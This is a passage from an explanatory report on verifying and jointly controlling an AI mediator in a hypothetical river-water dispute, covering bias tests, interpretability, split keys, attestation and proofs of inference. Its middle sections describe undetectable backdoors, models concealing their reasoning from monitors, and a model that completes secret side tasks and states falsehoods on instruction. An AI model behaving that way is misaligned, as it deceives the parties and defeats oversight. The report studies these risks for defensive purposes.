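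Replaying can miss a signal that a party has planted in its own submission. Suppose the model favours whichever side uses a certain phrase, and Velm's submission contains it. Swapping the names leaves the phrase in the same submission, so the model favours the side that wrote it both times and passes the test. To check for this, the councils can reword each submission without changing its meaning and generate the proposal again. Abboud and colleagues found that harmless rewording also changes answers, so the councils would need to compare averages over many runs.

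### Reading the model's internals and its reasoning

Interpretability tools try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activity into thousands of patterns that researchers can label, such as one that appears when the text mentions legal rights. Another, the linear probe, is a simple formula trained to detect a particular state in that activity. With an open-weight model, the councils could compare the patterns that appear when Karsa is upstream with those that appear when Velm is.

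As of December 2026, these tools can provide leads but cannot prove that a model is impartial. A labelled pattern may stand for several things, and researchers can explain only part of what a large model does. Probes have detected some models that researchers trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, but Lamerton and Roger note that it remains unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them. If the tools find a pattern that favours Karsa, the councils can suppress it and check whether the proposals change. If the tools find nothing, the model may still have a loyalty that they missed.

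Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the councils could require the operator to keep it. A line such as "Karsa's council will be pleased with this" would be valuable evidence. But models do not always write down what influenced them, and some can control what they write. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains and at completing secret side tasks undetected. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

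Its tests also found that Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to say something it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, if it judged the harm to be low. The operator writes a mediator's instructions, so the councils should test this directly. They can give the mediator a private message in which Karsa offers 50 per cent, instruct it to tell Velm that Karsa will never go below 55, and see what it tells Velm.

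A model's reasoning notes are much stronger evidence when they show bias than when they do not. Suppose that 40 per cent of biased models reveal the bias in their notes, and that 1 per cent of fair models write something that looks equally bad. An incriminating note should then multiply Velm's odds that the mediator is biased by 40, while clean notes should multiply its odds that the mediator is fair by only 0.99/0.60, or 1.65. If biased models become better at hiding their reasons and only 5 per cent reveal them, clean notes should multiply the odds of fairness by just 1.04.

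### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better tools may never be enough to detect some planted behaviour. A backdoor is a change that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret signal.

One of their proofs concerns testers who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone with the right formula can check but nobody can forge without a secret key. The altered model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Testers without the key cannot produce one, so no practical amount of testing will find an input on which the altered model differs from the honest one.

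Another proof covers testers who can read all the parameters and the training data. Training uses random numbers, and for certain simple models a dishonest developer can choose those numbers to plant a backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, an assumption that online banking security also relies on. The proof about full access applies to a particular kind of small network, much simpler than a language model. With the signature method, someone who has the parameters might notice the mechanism that checks the signature. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024) brings the problem closer to real mediators by describing a language model backdoor that testers cannot trigger even when they have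 the parameters. Passing every feasible test would therefore not rule out a backdoor, though none of this work shows that any existing mediator has one.

The main defense is to make a backdoor useless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is sometimes possible, but their method requires the correct answers to follow a simple mathematical pattern, and a fair division of a river has no such pattern. The councils can use a cruder version of the idea, because a signature hidden in a submission only triggers the backdoor if it reaches the mediator intact. If a clerk or a different model rewords every submission, and the community that wrote it approves the new version, a signature in the original wording is unlikely to survive. Rewording leaves the figures unchanged, so those can come from records that both councils have signed.

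If the councils repeat the fine-tuning of a fully open model, they can also take control of the random numbers away from the developer. Each council can write half of the random seed on paper and seal it in an envelope. They open both envelopes together just before training starts, so nobody can choose the combined number. This protects only the stage they repeat, and a backdoor from pretraining could remain.

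## Sharing control between the parties

Test results apply only to the version of the mediator that the councils tested. If the ministry can rewrite the prompt afterwards, Karsa and Velm have to trust the ministry again. Under joint control, nobody can change or run the mediator without both parties' consent. The fullest attempt to share control of an AI-assisted process was made in a much harder conflict than a river dispute.

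### The Israeli and Palestinian dialogues of 2024

Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, Konya and colleagues held a series of online dialogues with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilders. More than 100 people took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. Many people doubted that a joint dialogue could work, so each group began with its own round. Israeli Jews went first because the organisers thought the more powerful side should be the one to start without any encouraging signal from the others.

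In the separate rounds, each group listed its red lines, which covered what its members would not do themselves and what they would not accept from the other side. The lists of Israeli Jews and of Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza were compatible. For example, Palestinians would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Israeli Jews would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023, and this red line caused concern because it might have stopped people from discussing why the attack happened. A small group of Israelis and Palestinians who reviewed the results between rounds agreed that participants could explain what caused the attack but not claim that it was morally right.

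Every round followed the same steps:

1. Participants answered open questions anonymously on the platform Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software inferred the missing votes.
2. The organisers selected "bridging" answers, which had support across the divisions. They kept answers with high max-min agreement. They also used the method behind Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that looks for approval from people who usually disagree. This rescued answers that might have failed only because the software predicted low support in one small subgroup.
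3. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in those answers. It then wrote a statement for each idea, keeping the participants' own words and phrases.
4. Native speakers compared the statements with the original answers, and a group with members from every side revised them until it considered them fair.
5. Participants voted on the final statements, and ordinary arithmetic that anyone could repeat produced the results. AI had no part in this step.

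Representatives of each side jointly reviewed the work at the points where bias seemed most likely to enter. They checked all messages and questions before participants saw them, the drafted statements before the final vote, and the results afterwards. The technical team was mostly American and British, but the organisers made sure it also included Israelis and Palestinians.

The organisers' drafting software had worked well in English, but nobody knew whether to instruct the model in English or in Hebrew and Arabic. The organisers generated statements both ways and asked native speakers which set better reflected the original answers, without telling them how each set was made. The reviewers always preferred the statements generated from instructions and examples in their own language. In the joint round, participants could use Hebrew, Arabic or English. The organisers told them that Google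 Translate was translating their answers live, with no time for a person to check the translations.

About 120 people joined the joint round. They approved five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent agreement in every group. They also ranked the demands, and the organisers counted the rankings by both instant runoff and the Dowdall method. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the demand with the fewest first places. The Dowdall method gives a demand one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. Both counts averaged the three groups' results, so larger groups had no more influence than smaller ones.

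| Demand | Lowest agreement in any group | Place by instant runoff | Place by Dowdall points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 | 1 |
| Recognition of both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 | 5 |
| An international fund to prepare for a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| A place for civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 | 4 |
| A global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 | 3 |

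Recognition of trauma ranked second under one rule and last under the other, with the same ballots. An operator who could choose the rule after seeing the rankings could therefore have moved it three places without changing any votes.

Participants also approved five messages to people in the region. Across the messages, agreement in the least supportive group ranged from 84 per cent, for ending the occupation and the expansion of settlements, to 96 per cent, for both peoples' right to self-determination.

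These figures are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general, because the participants were volunteers who already worked for peace. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study rather than research. It had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the AI or the joint reviews contributed to the agreement. Konya and colleagues published only selected statements and no separate figures for each side, because they feared someone would use them to stir up division. Readers therefore cannot see which proposals failed. The statements are also fairly abstract, and they warn that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on the specific terms of a peace deal.

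Governments have since backed an international fund for Israeli-Palestinian peace. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, peacebuilders called for more governments to join it, according to ALLMEP's *At UN Security Council, Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders call on governments* (2026). But ALLMEP conceived the fund in 2004, so the idea did not come from the dialogues.

The joint reviews worked on things people could read. But readers cannot tell from a finished statement which answers the ranking software left out, and the model ran on OpenAI's computers, where neither side could inspect it. The separate rounds used a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and the joint round used one from January. That change may have been harmless, but in a negotiation over water, both sides should have to approve such a change.

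### A control plan for the river talks

Karsa and Velm can extend joint review by listing all the parts of the mediator that could bias a proposal and who must approve each one.

| Part | Who must approve it | What they approve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Both councils | The exact text, including any examples |
| Model | Both councils, on their own experts' advice | One file of parameters, identified by its hash, and settings such as the temperature |
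| Source documents | Both councils, for shared records | The flow records, the census and the text of the 1974 agreement |
| Languages | A native speaker from each community | Translations of the prompt, questions and proposals |
| Submissions | The community that wrote them | The wording that reaches the model |
| Drafting and counting | Both councils | The number of drafts, the rule for choosing among them and the tie-break |
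| Access | Both councils | The name of everyone who can log in to the machine |
| Any change | Everyone who approved the original | A marked copy, the reason for the change and new test results |

Neither council should have an unlimited veto over the documents the mediator reads. If both had to approve every document, Karsa could keep out a study of Velm's water shortages. Each council should therefore be free to submit its own documents, up to the same total length, and to attach a reply to the other council's.

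The councils should also decide in advance which changes require new tests. Correcting the spelling of a street name probably doesn't, but adding a sentence to the prompt does, since a single guideline was enough to slant Grok's output. If the model is replaced, the councils should test the new one against the whole specification. The need to retest is another reason to prefer open weights, because a company can retire a closed model during the talks, while the councils can keep their own copy of an open one.

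Either council should be able to stop the mediator on its own, but both should have to agree before it runs again. If the mediator reveals Velm's private limit to Karsa, for example, Velm should be able to switch it off without waiting for Karsa's permission.

### Split keys and the risk of deadlock

Unless something enforces the plan, the councils have only a promise that it will be followed. One way to enforce it is to set up the machine to reject any prompt, model or program without digital signatures from both councils. The ministry could still own and maintain the machine, but it could not load a new prompt without both councils' secret keys.

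The councils can also split a single key, such as the password that unlocks the private submissions. If the password is 58, Karsa might hold 83 and Velm 75. Adding the two numbers gives 158, and dropping the hundreds leaves 58. Karsa can't learn anything about the password from 83 alone, because any password from 0 to 99 is possible until Velm supplies its number. The same arithmetic works for real keys, which are far too long to guess.

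This arrangement fails if one official is ill or loses a key. A *k*-of-*n* scheme gives shares to *n* people and lets any *k* of them recover the secret. In the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 method, a secret that takes two shares to recover is the height at which a straight line crosses a graph's vertical axis. If the secret is 12 and the line rises by 5 at each step, the first three shares are the points at heights 17, 22 and 27. Any two of these points determine the line and so reveal the 12, but one point is not enough because infinitely many lines pass through it. Schemes that require more shares use a curve instead of a line.

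The choice of *k* and *n* determines who can overrule whom. Suppose each community has three keyholders and any four of the six can approve a change. Karsa's three then need to win over only one person from Velm. Requiring two of the three from each community is safer, because neither community can act alone or with a single keyholder from the other. If each keyholder is unreachable one day in ten, this scheme works on about 94 per cent of days, compared with 81 per cent for a scheme with one key per community.

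A third party could also hold a key, and any two of the three key holders could approve a change. Neither Karsa nor Velm could then block a change alone, but the third party and one council could change the mediator against the other council's wishes. Velm would have to trust the third party as it once had to trust the ministry.

Giving both councils a veto makes deadlock likely, and deadlock favours Karsa, which keeps its 60 per cent while the talks are stalled. Karsa could therefore object to one harmless correction after another until the dry season is over. The councils need to agree on how to break a deadlock before either knows which of them will want to break it.

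If the two councils disagree about a prompt, they can run the mediator with each version and have the panels vote on the resulting drafts. This works for most disputes over wording, because the votes are evidence of which version produces better terms. A third keyholder with narrow powers could settle the rest. For example, it might act only after seven days, and only to choose between the councils' written proposals. Each council would then have a reason to propose something moderate.

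They also need a fallback in case all this fails, and it should be about equally unwelcome to both. Handing the case to a human mediator while Karsa keeps 60 per cent would suit Karsa. An interim division of 55 to 45, halfway between the public positions, would give both a reason to return to the talks, though Karsa might reject it. If two options both meet the specification and neither council will yield, they can flip a coin that neither controls.

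### Why neither side should control the randomness

Even with an unbiased model, an operator can favour one side by secretly drawing several outputs and keeping the one that suits that side best. Suppose the mediator's proposals for Karsa's share follow a bell curve with an average of 52.5 per cent and a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the ministry draws ten proposals and shows the councils only the highest, the average proposal they see rises by about 1.5 points, to 54 per cent. That rise is three times the half-point limit on bias in the sample specification.

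| Secret draws | Average gain from keeping the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The party-swap test would find nothing wrong, because the model treats both communities alike. The proposal would not look suspicious either, since about one in 15 honest draws gives 54 per cent or higher. Five such proposals in a row would be strong evidence of cheating, but the talks may produce only one that matters.

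The remedy is to allow the operator only one draw. A random seed determines the software's choices when it writes, as it does in training. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed on the same equipment, the mediator should write the same text. If the councils set the seed together, the ministry cannot pick among several texts, and either council can later repeat the draw.

The councils have to lock the prompt, the documents and the submissions before anyone knows the seed. Otherwise the ministry could add a comma to the prompt, see what the mediator writes, and keep adjusting until it likes the result, with each trial effectively another secret draw. Velm could do the same with its own submission if it had a copy of the model.

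They also need a rule for failed outputs, such as a proposal that breaks off mid-sentence. The simplest is to increase the seed by one and try again, but only after both councils confirm that the output breaks a rule they wrote down beforehand. If the ministry alone could declare an output faulty, it could again get extra draws.

### A coin flip between people who distrust each other

If representatives of both councils can meet, they can open sealed envelopes together, as they would for the training seed. This is harder at a distance. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a divorced couple in different cities who want to flip a coin for the car, but neither will accept a result that the other simply announces.

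The solution uses hashes, which identify a text without revealing it:

1. Karsa and Velm each pick a random number from 0 to 999. Karsa picks 617 and Velm picks 848.
2. Each writes down its name, its number and a long string of random characters, and sends the other the hash of that text. Both have now committed to their numbers without revealing them.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each sends the full text. The other side hashes it and checks that the code matches.
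4. They add the numbers and keep the last three digits. Here 617 + 848 = 1,465, which gives 465. For a coin flip, an odd result means that Karsa wins and an even one that Velm wins.

If Velm picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, whatever Karsa picked. The same is true if Karsa picks at random, so each community only needs to trust its own number.

Without the random characters in the text, Velm could hash all 1,000 possible numbers and see which one matched Karsa's code. Without the names, Velm could send back Karsa's own code, wait for Karsa to reveal 617, and reveal 617 too. The sum of two identical numbers is always even, so Velm would always win.

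One weakness remains, because one party has to reveal first. If Karsa reveals 617, Velm knows that the result is 465 and that it has lost. Velm could then claim that its computer had crashed and ask for a new flip. If Karsa agrees once, Velm's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

No exchange of messages between two parties can remove this weakness completely. *Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory, which starts from a 1986 proof by Richard Cleve. Cleve showed that if the honest party must always end up with a result, a cheat can shift the odds by an amount proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of rounds. Taking the majority of *m* separate flips still lets a cheat shift the odds by about 1/√*m*, but more complicated methods come close to Cleve's limit.

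The problem is much easier if the procedure can end without a result when a party walks out. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that methods with negligible bias then exist for any number of cheating parties. For a coin flip, Karsa and Velm can also agree that a council loses if it doesn't reveal its number by the deadline, so that it gains nothing by quitting.

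No seed is an obvious loss for either council, so that rule doesn't work. If the councils agreed to use Karsa's number alone whenever Velm walked out, Velm could compare two possible proposals and pick the better one, a gain of 0.56 standard deviations. But Velm would first have to run the model with both seeds, and a deadline of a few seconds would probably leave too little time for that. If the numbers were much longer, Velm could not work out every possible proposal in advance.

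Adding a third contributor offers stronger protection. Buchbinder and colleagues note that completely fair methods exist when most of the participants are honest. A university could also supply a number, and each of the three could split its number so that any two can recover it. If Velm walked out, Karsa and the university would rebuild Velm's number and finish. The method fails if two of the three conspire, and it requires a public noticeboard or an equivalent so that nobody can send different messages to different participants.

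### How arms inspectors share equipment

Nuclear disarmament has a similar problem. A country that dismantles a warhead can't let foreign inspectors study its design, and the inspectors can't take the country's word for what is in a sealed container. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a joint project, begun in 2007, to build an "information barrier", a device that measures radiation from the container and shows only a pass or a fail, depending on whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. An AI mediator that receives both communities' private limits and reveals only a proposal raises much the same problem, since each side has to rely on an answer without seeing everything behind it.

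Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on a design and built two prototypes from it, one in each country (UK government, 2012), so neither asked the other to accept a finished device. The first field test took place in June 2009 (UK government, 2010). Hoibraten (2011) describes a deliberately simple, modular design with cheap parts that anyone can buy. The team also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in a language close to the chip's own instructions, to learn which was easier to check. By 2015 the device had measured real plutonium in Scotland, but both countries still called it a research tool.

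Their report distinguishes trust, which is a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Two countries may barely trust each other and still be confident that each would notice if the other cheated. Karsa and Velm need this kind of confidence, and joint design can provide it even if their relations never improve.

Good equipment was not enough in a 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, where Norwegians played the inspectors. For security reasons, their hosts would not show them plans of the building or explain how the container was made. The hosts also described the site ambiguously. The inspectors left unsure what happened there and whether the hosts could fool the detector. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that only agreed, unambiguous procedures protect against a change in either side's behaviour. For the river talks, this means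 defining terms such as "faulty output" before anyone has a reason to argue about them.

Joint design also doesn't settle who handles the equipment last. The host wants a final private check that it won't leak secrets, and the inspectors want a final private check that the host hasn't altered it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a way to satisfy both. The two sides design the equipment together, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host checks several identical copies. The inspectors then pick one at random for the measurement and at least one more to take home and dismantle. Both sides seal the spares.

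If the host has tampered with one unit in ten and the inspectors pick at random, the tampered unit is in use only one time in ten. Tampering with more units improves those odds but also makes it likelier that the inspectors take one home. Assuming that they always recognise a tampered unit when they dismantle it, the host's chances of using one without being caught are:

| Tampered units out of ten | Inspectors dismantle one | Inspectors dismantle three |
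|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 13% |
| 5 | 28% | 6% |
| 9 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

Karsa and Velm could buy ten identical computers and use a joint coin flip to choose one for the mediator and three for inspection. This would be affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model such as the smaller Apertus, which can run on a good desktop computer. With a larger model, they could apply the method to individual computer parts. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues recommend small modules in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* because they are cheaper to duplicate and easier to carry home.

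### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Random selection catches a host that tampers with some copies but not others. Software rarely needs this protection, because comparing hashes immediately shows whether two files are identical. The greater danger is a bias in the original, which every copy shares. MacArthur and colleagues assume that inspectors can fully take a device apart, given enough time and access, but nobody can yet do this with a large language model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that methods for looking inside neural networks do not produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. Velm could therefore examine the model on its own premises for a year and still miss a hidden loyalty.

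The incentives differ too. Arms treaties are usually reciprocal, so the host has a reason to behave because it will later be the inspector. The ministry lacks that incentive because it will never have to rely on a mediator run by Velm. The 2012 proposal also assumes that both sides want the agreement to succeed, whereas Karsa may be content for the talks to fail.

Finally, software is easier to replace than a sealed detector. The two units must stay identical after the selection, and MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can be especially hard to ensure when the equipment is large and is in a distant facility controlled by the host. An inspector at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace at a data centre would distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one.

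Rival governments might build a data centre that they both trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could take years of collaboration. They would need to be sure that no company that designs or makes the chips had hidden a weakness in them. Karsa and Velm can worry less about this, because a chip manufacturer has little reason to interfere in a dispute between two small communities. They could keep their chosen computer offline in a room with two padlocks, with each council holding the key to one. If the mediator runs in the ministry's data centre instead, the councils need other evidence of which program is answering them.

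## Proving that the tested system is the one running

If the mediator runs in the ministry's data centre, the ministry can load another model after the tests, add a sentence to the approved prompt, or edit a proposal before sending it to the councils. The councils would see only the text they receive, which would probably look much as they expected.

The running system can also differ from the tested one without any ill intent. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Moonshot compared the companies offering its Kimi K2 model in 2025, some scored only 61 to 72 per cent for similarity to a reference version, on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. The paper also describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely words. Nobody noticed for weeks, although some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese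 characters.

### What a hash can settle

The councils can use a hash function to record exactly what they tested. SHA-256, a common one, turns "hello" into a code that starts 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts 185f8db3. Changing one comma in the prompt, or one of the model's billions of parameters, would change the code just as completely.

The parties should hash the model file, the prompt, the settings, the shared documents and the software that runs the model. They can then list the five hashes on a page, hash that page, and both sign the result. The final hash is only 64 characters long, so they can print it in a newspaper or read it over the phone.

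The signed code commits the ministry to the agreed prompt, because the ministry cannot later pass off a different prompt as the agreed one. But the code does not show what the ministry is running, since the ministry could display the right code beside the output of the wrong model. Four methods can connect the code to the output.

| Method | What a successful check shows | Extra cost | What the parties must trust |
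|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the session | The agreed model and prompt produce this text | Running the model again | Their own machines |
| Attestation | A genuine chip ran the agreed program | A few per cent | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this reply | About 40 to 95 times the normal computing | Mathematical assumptions and the checking software |
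| Secure multiparty computation | The result follows from both sides' secret inputs | Small for simple questions, minutes per word for a language model | Mathematical assumptions and their own machines |

### Rerunning the session

If the model has open weights, each council can keep a copy and repeat the session with the same documents and the jointly chosen seed. If the ministry had secretly told the mediator to treat existing agreements as settled, a rerun with the agreed prompt would soon produce different words from the original session, and the council would know that something had changed.

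An honest rerun can also produce different words. Computers round after every step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds up to 101.

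The order can depend on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the machine is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different answers. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that such switches are rare at any given word, but that the texts diverge after the first switch.

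For the river talks, the best solution is to remove the variation by using software that does the calculations in the same order regardless of the machine's workload. If both councils run it on the same type of chip as the ministry, the texts should match exactly. *LLM-42* notes that a fixed order wastes much of a chip's ability to do many things at once, but a mediator with two clients doesn't need to be fast.

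*MarginGate* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it repeats only the steps where the two most likely words have nearly equal scores. Repeating 15 to 19 per cent of the steps was enough to make two models' outputs reproducible. The method works only when the model always picks the most likely word, as it does at a temperature of zero. That setting is the easiest to check, but it can turn a slight bias into a consistent one.

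If the machines do differ, the councils can use the method in *DiFR*. It relies on the way most software picks words. The model gives every candidate a score, the software adds a random amount determined by the seed, and the highest total wins. A council feeds the finished text into its own copy, which is faster than writing the text again, and calculates the totals at each word. For example:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random amount | Total |
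|---|---|---|---|
| share | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| portion | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| quota | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

The council's copy would write "share". If the ministry's text contains "portion", the gap is only 0.1 and rounding could explain it. If it contains "quota", the gap is 2.8 and rounding is unlikely to explain it. The council averages the gaps over many words and compares the result with the average from runs it knows were honest.

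In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. About 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that an operator had stored the parameters at much lower precision to save money. For one model, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect when the honest runs came from different types of chip.

An average can hide a single altered number, so the councils should also look at the largest gap. Even then, the operator could choose either option wherever two tokens are nearly tied. If eight tokens in a 400-token proposal (2 per cent) are near-ties, settling each one either way gives up to 2⁸ = 256 texts that would pass. Most would differ only in style, but a near-tie between "52" and "53" would matter, so the councils should insist on an exact match if they can.

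Other checks compare fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues' version needs just two tokens to detect the lower precision. But they warn that an operator could write any text, run it through the right model, and send the genuine fingerprints that result. An official at the ministry could therefore write the proposal and still pass the check, because fingerprints don't show whether the model generated a text or only processed it.

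*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) points out that a checker can start a rerun at any word, given the text before it, so Velm could recheck only the sentences that set the shares and the August minimum. But all these checks require the complete input, which Velm cannot have if it includes Karsa's secrets.

### Attestation, step by step

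A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, about the program in that area. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the usual exchange, which would work like this for Velm:

1. Before the talks, both councils inspect the mediator's software and record its hash.
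2. On the day, Velm picks a new random number, say 60417, and sends it to the machine.
3. The chip hashes the program in its protected area. It signs that hash and Velm's number together, using a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
4. Velm uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It then checks that the hash is the recorded one and that the number is 60417.

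Without a new number each time, the ministry could save a signature from a session that ran the tested program and send it again after changing the program. Karsa should send its own number so that it doesn't have to rely on Velm's check.

The ministry could still obtain a valid attestation from an honest machine and then send the councils messages from a different one. Duddu and He's system prevents this by signing every answer. Each signature covers the hashes of the prompt, the inputs, the model and the output, so Velm can hash the proposal it received and check whether the signature matches.

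Attestation adds little computing time. Duddu and He cite tests in which running a model in a protected area slowed it by less than 7 per cent. In their own question-answering tests, producing the attestations added at most 0.13 per cent. Hashing a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters took about a minute and was done only once.

But attestation shows only which program ran. If the agreed model has a hidden loyalty to Karsa, the chip will still sign its slanted proposals. The councils also need to know what the recorded hash stands for. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) concludes that full attestation in practice requires open models and open software.

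### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed model wrote a reply without revealing its parameters or relying on a chip's secret key. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If the operator claims that C = AB, a checker can pick a random column of numbers, r, and test whether:

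Cr = A(Br)

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the operator reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), multiplying the reported product by r gives (41, 94), while multiplying B by r and then A by the result gives (41, 93), which exposes the error. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. Modern proof systems use more elaborate versions of this test, which let the checker work from a commitment to the matrices.

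Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for language models. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for much larger models. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

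FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The operator first commits to the model, which takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times the chip time of running the model normally, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

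*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, identifies gaps in FlashProve that would matter to a mediator. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard than being the model's first choice. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as if it were complete. The ministry could therefore take a proposal that gave Karsa 52 per cent "provided that it guarantees a minimum flow in August" and delete everything after "52 per cent".

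Sable's proofs cover every token, the random choices and the point where the reply ends. Proving 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, took 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost 6.4 cents. Proofs for 500 mediator requests of that length would cost $32 and take about 13 hours of computing, so cost is no longer a serious obstacle for a dispute of this size.

Sable changes the model by replacing its usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so that every step has exactly one right answer. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. The councils would have to run their party-swap tests on the whole-number version, since that is the one whose answers they can prove.

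The proofs are also not zero-knowledge, because they reveal some of the model's internal values and the checker has to see the entire input. Seeing the input helps against a secret prompt, since a proof with hidden instructions fails the check. But Velm couldn't check a proposal based on Karsa's private limit without learning the limit. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system designed to keep prompts, reasoning and parameters private as well. Parts of its privacy argument are unfinished, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

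*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster but less thorough method. The operator commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. This kind of spot check is better at detecting that the whole model has been replaced than at detecting a small change, which one path might miss.

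The software that produces and checks these proofs is new and complicated. Anthropic used the proof checker Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly. Each council should have its own expert compile the checking program.

### Replacing the mediator with a calculation

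For some tasks, the parties don't need a mediator. In game theory, a mediator may pick a pair of instructions at random from an agreed list and privately give each player one of them. In 2000, the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed that two players can produce the same result without a third party by exchanging encrypted messages. Their method is a form of secure multiparty computation, in which people calculate a result from their secret inputs and learn nothing except that result.

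Suppose the councils want to know whether both would sign a particular draft, but neither wants to be the only one to say yes. They can use a garbled circuit:

1. Karsa makes up four random keys: one for its own yes, one for its own no, and the same for Velm.
2. Karsa locks four digital boxes, one for each combination of answers, so that each needs the two matching keys. The box for two yeses contains "deal" and the others contain "no deal". Karsa shuffles the boxes and sends them to Velm.
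3. Karsa also sends the key for its own answer. The key is a random number, so Velm can't tell whether it means yes or no.
4. Velm obtains the key for its own answer by oblivious transfer, a method that gives it one of its two keys without letting Karsa learn which.
5. Velm can now open exactly one box. It reads the result and tells Karsa.

If Velm answers no, it sees "no deal" whatever Karsa answered, so it never learns whether Karsa was willing. This basic version assumes that both sides follow the steps. Karsa could put false results in the boxes, or Velm could misreport what it read. Stronger versions add checks against such cheating.

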